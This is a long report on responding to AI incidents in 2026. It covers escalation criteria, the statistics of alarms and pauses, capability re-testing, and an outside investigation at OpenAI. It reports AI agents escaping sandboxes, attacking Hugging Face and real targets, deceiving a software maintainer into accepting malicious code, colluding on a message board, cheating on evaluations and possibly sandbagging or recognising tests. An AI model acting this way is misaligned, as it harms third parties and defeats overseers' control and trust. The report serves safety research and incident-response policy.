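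O'Brien and colleagues differ from the Forum most on who is in charge. They want a government coordinator to receive reports, sort them and pass them to the agencies that can act, while the Forum leaves the response with the developer. In practice, the two arrangements could coexist, since a coordinator is too removed from the developer's systems to pause a run at short notice, and a developer can't patch a power company's software. The coordinator may be most useful in the first hours for handling risks that no agency is clearly responsible for. O'Brien and colleagues found that this was true in the US of problems such as model autonomy and deception, and propose that the coordinator handle these itself until a more suitable body takes them on.

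RAND's crisis simulations showed the weakness of leaving everything to the developer. Governments depended on what the developer chose to share, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). These were only simulations, but the dependence matches what happened in July, when only OpenAI could search its own records.

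Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial incidents. In accidental incidents, people lose control through systemic causes, such as automated systems interacting too quickly for them to follow. For these he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash, and which operators can quickly reset. In adversarial incidents, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. For these he wants escalating measures that officials authorise and maintain until they have verified that the system is safe.

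But responders often won't know which kind they are facing. Gomez and colleagues considered making intent an escalation criterion but rejected it, partly because people can rarely determine intent at triage. They point out that the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. The July agents would have been hard to classify even with full information, because they worked around controls on purpose but were trying to pass a test. The mildest measures on Gruetzemacher's two lists are similar, so responders can isolate or stop the system before they settle the question of intent.

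### How serious is it?

Most severity scales grade the harm or the loss of control. They are useful for comparing incidents afterwards but hard to apply in the first hour, when a responder rarely knows how much harm has occurred and cannot know how long it will persist. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI have four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses severity and persistence to distinguish "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* runs to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work.

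O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing from a system that the US cybersecurity agency uses for software flaws. It converts a few attributes, such as technical impact, how easily an attack could be automated and the effect on public well-being, into an instruction such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act". They prefer this to a widely used numerical score, which they criticise as subjective and too narrowly technical. A system that produces instructions is probably the better choice for triage, but people can still disagree when they use it. They note that one person might take a "high" rating to mean about ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more.

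Gomez and colleagues tested their eight criteria on real cases. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the case is in scope. A case that passes both must be escalated immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or loss of control by the developer. The remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage, and near misses that reveal a wider weakness.

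For each of the ten incidents, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at what point, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see what would change the answer. They escalated five cases for an international response, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. Near misses were harder to grade. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored 2 to 3 out of 5, but misuse of the tokens could have raised it to 4 or 5. The case qualified for an alert because of the near-miss criterion.

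Harm that accumulates slowly was even harder to triage. Users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, and a single image might score 2 or 3. The researchers escalated the case by treating the images as a cluster, but their account is not entirely consistent. They say that the cluster passed a gate requiring severity 4, but also that it reached only level 3 in each category of harm and that the method cannot add categories together. The escalation therefore seems to have depended partly on judgement as well as on the rules.

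The study is useful, but it covers only ten cases, and the researchers tested their own criteria without an independent list of right answers to compare with. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. One of the cases they discarded was an allegation that OpenAI did not warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting. They discarded it because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not its cause. That may be correct for an international AI response, but a company that applied the same filter to all its alerts could miss an urgent reason to call the police.

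The most useful idea for the first hours is a trigger that doesn't wait for harm. Gomez and colleagues would use one when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. The July attack met the last condition because each company had half the evidence, and it would have qualified as a loss of developer control once OpenAI understood it. The criteria might not have helped much on 27 June, because staff knew only about a network scan, and a rule about loss of control is of little use to people who don't recognise one. The forum post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* makes the general point that escalation rules fail if the person applying them lacks the necessary data.

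### When an alarm justifies a pause

A simple calculation shows why responders can be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alarm in 90% of real incidents and in 1% of ordinary runs, and that 1 run in 1,000 is a real incident. These figures are invented. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
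| Ordinary runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. The tool is fairly accurate, but ordinary runs are so common that most of its alarms are false.

Whether to pause also depends on the losses involved. Pausing is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the incident is real, *L* is the loss that a pause would then avert, and *C* is the loss that the pause itself causes. If *C* is 1% of *L*, the break-even probability is 1%, and an 8% chance is well above that. At that ratio, pausing for all 1,089 alarms would cause about as much loss as 11 incidents and avert 90.

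Suppose a second signal then arrives, such as a record from another company showing a login from the developer's network, and this signal is 50 times more likely in a real incident than in a false alarm. The odds rise from 90 to 999 to 4,500 to 999, or a probability of about 82%. The first alarm already justifies a pause that causes little disruption, but the second signal can justify more disruptive measures. If the loss from pausing were 10% of the loss from the incident, the first alarm alone would fall just short of justifying a pause, while the two signals together would more than justify it.

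The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 1 run in 10,000 is a real incident, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 0.9%, and even the minimally disruptive pause falls just short of worthwhile. Developers probably don't know this base rate accurately, particularly for a new model. A false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 1% has almost the same effect, and could easily occur in cyber tests, where agents do suspicious things as part of their assigned work.

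The second signal must also be independent of the first, meaning that whatever caused a false alarm in one would not tend to cause it in the other. Two tools that read the same log will often be wrong together. If, once the first alarm has gone off, the second signal is only twice as likely in a real incident as in a false alarm, the probability of a real incident rises to about 15%, not 82%. If an agent can interfere with its monitors, the tool may catch far fewer than 90% of real incidents, and the absence of an alarm is then weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

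The calculation also treats runs as separate, but in July hundreds of agents shared information. A responder should therefore look at the total number of alarms as well as at each one. With 10,000 runs a day, the tool would produce about 109 alarms on a normal day. A day with 150 would be a strong sign that something had changed, even though each alarm would still probably be false. For slow, widespread harms, Gomez and colleagues similarly recommend setting a normal level and escalating when the rate departs from it.

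Finally, the 1% figure assumes a narrow pause. At 109 alarms a day, a developer that stopped all its work at every alarm would never do any work. The first alarm should normally stop one run or a group of connected runs. Even at 82%, responders would be wrong almost one time in five, so wider pauses should require more evidence or a more serious threat. Gruetzemacher similarly considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do catastrophic damage.

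### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after the summer's incidents, though mostly well after the first hours. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI announced this on 18 August, four weeks after identifying its agents as the attackers. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

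By then OpenAI had confirmed what had happened, and Anthropic had disclosed its own models' breaches a month earlier. These pauses gave the companies time to repair their safeguards. The calculation above applies to an earlier decision, which OpenAI handled poorly in June and July. Stopping one hacking test on 27 June would presumably have been far less disruptive than the investigation, the damage to other companies and the weeks of lost training that followed. That is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the case for a pause did not depend on staff thinking an attack was likely.

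OpenAI's response in September looks closer to a graded procedure. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both may have contributed. If the September event was the trigger, OpenAI went from a narrow pause to a broad one in at most five days, but it took much longer if the trigger was the summer incidents.

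OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This is stricter than its approach in early July, when it resumed testing after fixing the flaw it had found. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident, and it has commercial reasons to restart. The condition would be easier to trust if the new safeguards had to pass a published test or if an outside evaluator had to agree.

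Anthropic's breaches happened during evaluations, so halting some of them was a natural precaution. However, evaluations are also a main source of evidence about what a model can do, and that evidence is especially valuable after an incident. A long halt could reduce the risk from testing but leave the company less informed about its models. The sensible compromise is to stop tests that could reach real systems and continue those that can run in full isolation, although the summer's incidents showed that developers can be wrong about which tests are isolated.

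Neither company has published an estimate of what its pauses cost or what losses it expected them to prevent, so we can't tell whether the pauses met the 1% condition. We know only that both companies later judged the cost acceptable.

### False alarms and secrecy

One objection to acting early is that most early actions will be unnecessary. Each one interrupts somebody's work, and staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one may stop taking them seriously. The same happens to anyone who receives too many reports, and O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a US hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. They warn that companies afraid of liability will over-report if the definitions are vague. They estimate that a coordinating office with 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. The imaginary monitoring tool above would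 produce that many alarms in about ten days, so developers would have to do the first sorting themselves.

To speed up the rest, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted reporters, such as developers and established evaluators, an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. But this favours those with the least incentive to report. Hugging Face was the first to recognise the attack, though it had no special standing to report on OpenAI's models. A better filter might prioritise any report with checkable evidence, whoever sends it.

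The Forum argues that if a deadline assumes a company has already found the root cause, reports will be premature and unreliable. This is a fair criticism of deadlines that require an explanation, but a weak argument against early notice, because a company can say what it saw, what it has stopped and what it does not yet know, and correct the details later. People who pass the notice on have to keep the uncertainty in it, because a tentative finding can easily sound firm by the time it reaches a minister or a journalist.

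The case for secrecy is stronger at this stage than later. O'Brien and colleagues want to limit early knowledge of a dangerous capability to those who can defend against it, since publicity could alert people who would misuse it. They would also protect reporting companies from regulatory liability and leaks of trade secrets, while penalising missing or inaccurate reports. Without some protection, companies might well say less, as the Forum also warns.

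These arguments mostly concern technical details, which few people need. They do not justify keeping a possible victim uninformed, because warning a system's owner gives no new information to an agent already inside it. Responders can usually give passwords and network addresses to those at risk, give transcripts and test results to evaluators and officials, and tell the public that an investigation is under way, what has been paused and when to expect an update. The four outside services whose accounts the agents used in July could have cancelled the exposed credentials sooner if they had known about them, without being told how the attack worked.

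## What does it take to test a model for a dangerous capability after a failure?

Once responders have stopped the run and saved the records, testers have to find out what the model can do. They can re-run the incident by putting the same model in the same situation many times and counting how often it does the same thing. They can also measure its general capability by giving it hard tasks of the same kind, with good tools and no safeguards, to see how far it gets. After the July attack, a re-run could have shown how often OpenAI's agents would leave their sandbox to look for answers, while a general test could have shown whether they could break into a company with better defences than Hugging Face.

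### What testers need

Both tests use much the same inputs, and outsiders can get some of them only from the developer.

| Input | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | Only the developer, unless it has published the weights |
| A version without safeguards | Only the developer, with the same exception |
| The original prompts and tools | Whoever ran the agent: the developer, a customer or an evaluator |
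| The logs | The operator has the transcripts and the victim has its own logs, but often only the developer has the full chain of thought |
| A safe test environment | Anyone with the skill, time and money to build one |
| A computing budget | Anyone can pay, but the developer decides how much outsiders may use a closed model |
| Domain experts | Universities, companies, governments and evaluators |
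| Security clearance | People whom a government has vetted |

The exact version matters because a developer can change a model a great deal without changing its name. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests of that Anthropic model in April 2026 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a different point in its development) completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. An investigator who used the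 May checkpoint to study an April incident would have tested a different system from the one involved.

Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. A developer can switch off its classifiers for a trusted tester, but refusal training changes the model itself, so removing it normally takes a separate version. For its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version. Outsiders without such help have to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, and this is getting harder. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, the time UK AISI needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This is good for safety,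 but it also slows down outside investigators.

To re-run an incident, a tester needs the original prompt, including its flaws. In late July, agents in UK AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, one agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI says the task prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* adds that in a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. Clarifying and correcting this prompt before re-running the incident would have removed one of its probable causes.

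Testers use the logs to work out what to recreate, and can also search them for earlier cases of the same failure. After its own agents' break-ins, Anthropic scanned a large body of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing similar or worse. This evidence is valuable because no outside tester could produce that many runs, but it depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another. Outside testers often have less information. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

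A test environment has to be realistic enough to bring out the behaviour and isolated enough to contain it. UK AISI gave its July agents live internet access for realism, and now says it will have to justify such access each time. Good environments also take a long time to build. UK AISI spent five months on "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Nobody can build such an environment in the week after an incident, so testers use what they already have.

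The computing budget, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), limits how long the model can keep trying. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. When GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI had given some older models only 10 million tokens on The Last Ones. The same limit on Zero Energy would have stopped a typical successful run less than a seventh of the way through, and testers might have concluded that the model could not solve the range.

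Domain experts write the tasks, judge whether a success is genuine and notice when a model is stuck on something trivial. SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped UK AISI with Zero Energy. Some questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also require security clearance, because the correct answers are state secrets. An expert without clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or nonsense, and a government may not want a developer to store the questions at all.

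### Re-running the incident

To re-run an incident, testers start with a copy of everything the agent had at the time, including files left behind by other agents. They replace the real targets with simulated ones, run the model many times and count how often the behaviour recurs. They then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the scope, to find out what the behaviour depends on.

UK AISI used information from earlier incidents when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation that resembled the July case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local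 systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain its behavior.

The percentages depend on details of the set-up. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers had also given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another team might get a much lower rate if it left out the summary or set the automated reply to refuse permission.

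After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI therefore found the newer model much better behaved, while UK AISI found it worse. Both results could be accurate, since the testers used different situations and counted different things. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although OpenAI's system card did describe them.

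The conflict shows the danger of relying on a single re-run. A developer can train its next model to avoid a known failure, and that model may then pass a test built around the failure but misbehave in a slightly different situation. No public evidence shows that this happened with GPT-6 Astra, but the possibility is a good reason for someone outside the developer to write some of the test variants and keep them secret until the test.

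Testers who can't reproduce an incident should be slow to call it a fluke, because the re-run may lack something that mattered. In UK AISI's July tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and OpenAI's agents had their message board. A single agent starting in a clean environment has none of these. The model may also have recognised the test, and chance can explain a clean result too. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, testers who run it 20 times will see no misbehaviour about 36% of the time.

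A re-run in which the behaviour does not recur also doesn't cast doubt on whether the incident happened, because the original logs establish that. A successful reproduction is much more informative. It shows that the test conditions are enough to produce the behaviour, and testers can then remove them one by one to see which ones are necessary.

### Measuring the general capability

Testers can start a general capability test before anyone has reconstructed the incident, as long as they know which model was responsible. Eliciting a model's capabilities well takes a large budget, repeated attempts and experts who read the transcripts to see why the model failed at a task. Extra training during testing is especially important for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it. UK AISI found in work on open-weight protein models that leaving dangerous material out of the training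 data was an effective safeguard, but that later training might undo it.

The tests range from narrow exercises to attacks on realistic systems. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, each testing one skill, such as analysing a program or breaking an encryption scheme. A cyber range like The Last Ones tests whether a model can combine those skills, though The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was harder because it had security software, restricted administrator access and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

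UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which suggests that even expert predictions are a poor substitute for testing. It describes the results as a minimum, because better tools, more computing or a human assistant could have helped the models. That is true of this range, but real networks may be harder to break into. Nobody was watching Zero Energy for intruders, one standard password protection was off, and a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems directly. The NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

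The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware instead. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws, but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the "elite" ones. Someone who had seen only Zero Energy would probably rate the model's abilities higher than someone who had seen only Irregular's hardest challenges. After an incident, the best test is the one that most resembles the systems at risk.

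Testers also have to check that the model hasn't seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the flaws or their solutions might have appeared in the training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination is a particular problem after a famous incident, because reports of it will end up in the training data of later models.

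### What a few runs can show

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which suggests a success rate of 30%, but true rates from about 7% to 65% are all reasonably compatible with that result. This range is the 95% interval. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only about one time in 40. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as unlikely.

Ten runs are therefore too few to rank models. GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, with an interval of about 3% to 56%, so these results don't show whether it is better or worse than the earlier Mythos checkpoint, which succeeded in 3 of 10. Even the newer Mythos checkpoint's 6 out of 10 is not clearly an improvement on that. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least that large in either direction could still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint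 also solved Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved.

The number of runs matters much less if the question is whether the model can do something at all. One genuine success would have shown that Claude Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones. Ruling out a dangerous capability therefore takes longer than establishing one.

Suppose a model does something with probability *p* in each run. The chance that it never does so in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so a tester who sees nothing in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The table gives this upper limit for different numbers of runs, along with the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

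| Number of runs | Upper limit if nothing happens | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 30 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Three thousand runs are feasible for a short task but not for a long one. At the median cost and length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $500,000 and take 19 days with 100 copies working at once. The testers would most likely see the behaviour only a few times. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This saves money, but testers still need many runs to observe a rare behaviour.

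In UK AISI's July incident, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, with an interval of about 4.5% to 14%. This figure combines seven models and hides the differences between them. UK AISI says that all the unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5 and from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results can be separated by model. The intervals below use the Wilson method, a standard formula that gives a slightly higher upper limit than 3/*n* when no unsanctioned actions occur.

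| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

For somebody deciding what to do about Mythos 5, 21% is a much better starting point than 8%. But even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. Some agents picked up accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them, and UK AISI traces most of the behaviour to one sustained line of activity. The nine runs may therefore contain only as much information as a few independent ones. The prompt error also affected only some runs, so the 21% is an average of two different situations.

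Missing sample sizes cause a simpler problem. Help Net Security reports the 29.2% and 6.3% from UK AISI's simulated attacks without the number of runs. If they represent 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, the intervals are 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. These do not overlap, so GPT-6 Astra almost certainly attacks more often. If they represent 7 attacks in 24 runs and 1 in 16, the intervals are 15% to 49% and 1% to 28%, which is much weaker evidence of a difference. Evaluators should always publish the counts along with the percentages.

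### Why results are unstable

An interval covers only the luck of the draw. It leaves out the evaluators' choices about what to count, which can matter more. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

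| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest of the three estimates for the same model is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on test scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a sensible fallback, but it meant that an independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's own figures.

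How testers should count cheating depends on the purpose of the test. If they want to know whether the model can do honest software work, an attempt that cheats should count as a failure. After a hacking incident, however, getting at a hidden answer is some evidence of the ability they are worried about. UK AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to decide how to count it before they see the results.

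Another problem is that a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well, or deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. In April, UK AISI described a sandboxed agent that identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and worked out a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. UK AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

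Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking imaginary targets. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the targets turned out to be real. UK AISI could not say for certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. This uncertainty matters because the usefulness of a simulated re-run depends on what the original agent believed. If it believed it was in a simulation, the re-run recreates that belief quite well. If it knew the targets were real, a re-run that it recognises as a simulation tests its behaviour under a different belief.

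The chain of thought can help show whether a model suspects a test, since models sometimes write that they do. But a model can also notice a test without writing it down, and OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A good test result is therefore hard to interpret. Comparing tests with records of real use would probably resolve this, but evaluators outside the developer rarely see those records.

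### How quickly the answers come

Cyber tests are the fastest because a computer can run many copies at once and check whether each succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Once the range is built, a dozen parallel runs can finish within a few days, and for GPT-6.2 Astra they would cost about $2,000.

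Deciding what the results mean takes longer. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI took another 25 days, until 1 September, to conclude that the model had reached this level, even though it had the model, the logs and as much computing as it chose to use. Part of the reason is that the definition requires success against many systems, so a single impressive attack would not be enough.

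Explaining a model's behaviour seems to be slower still. UK AISI stopped the July runs within an hour of the alert, but took until 23 October, 87 days after the discovery, to publish its examination of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Some of that time will have gone on writing and checking. Short tests can also miss problems that develop over long periods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview agents more widely inside the company, but that the most worrying behaviours appeared only in later, monitored use.

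Biological capabilities take longer to test because testers usually need to find out whether a model helps a person do laboratory work. Testers can check a model's knowledge in hours with written questions, and DSIT reported in 2025 that models already outperformed researchers with PhDs on such tests. But someone who knows the steps may still be unable to carry them out. To measure how much a model helps, researchers have to recruit people, randomly assign them to work with or without it, train them in safety and wait for the experiments to finish. They also have to use harmless substitutes for anything dangerous, which leaves some doubt about how well the results apply to a real weapon.

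Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices from June to August 2025, but the result was unclear. Part of the difficulty is that such trials need many people. If researchers divided 153 people into two equal groups and about a fifth of each succeeded, luck alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the groups. A model could therefore provide a worrying amount of help without the trial clearly detecting it. DSIT was more confident, announcing that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Both findings could be right, because AI could help with some tasks while its effect on others remains unclear. The models that Hong and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and a new trial would take months to organise and run.

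A prepared team with the developer's help can show within a few days of a hacking incident that a model has a particular ability, because one genuine success is enough. If the team can recreate the original conditions, 30 runs without a failure would also rule out a failure rate above about 10% under those conditions, assuming the model did not recognise the test. In that time, the team cannot rule out a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs of a long task, and it can give only a provisional explanation of what the model did. After an incident involving biology, it can test what the model knows but not how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. Results from the first week may therefore justify restricting a model, but they will rarely justify lifting restrictions.

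## What could outside investigators establish inside OpenAI?

After the July attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises and study the records of its agents. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. They reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own technical report.

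The outside investigators established fairly well what the agents did and the reasons they gave. They learned much less about why the models had become inclined to behave this way, and they had agreed in advance not to examine how OpenAI's staff handled the incident.

### The terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's cyber classifiers hindered the investigators' work at first, much as commercial filters had blocked Hugging Face's staff, until OpenAI provided GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

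The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself, ExploitGym, contribute to the behaviour?

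The first six questions closely follow a plan for such investigations that METR had published a day earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The questions omit three topics from METR's plan: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. All seven questions therefore concern the models or the test, not what OpenAI's staff knew or decided.

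### The evidence

OpenAI supplied a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. The board had 1.2 million relevant entries, mostly fragments of files that agents had split up to post. The reassembled entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The messages were long strings of abbreviations that made little sense out of context, and a transcript showed only one agent's view, so neither source was much use alone. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could see why an agent had sent a message and what its readers did next. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the estimates by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and the largest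 was about nine hours.

Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged three million tokens, or just over two million words, one person reading at normal speed would need about 150 hours per transcript and more than 100 working years for the whole set. The investigators instead had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and then read selected excerpts themselves.

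### What the agents were trying to do

Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

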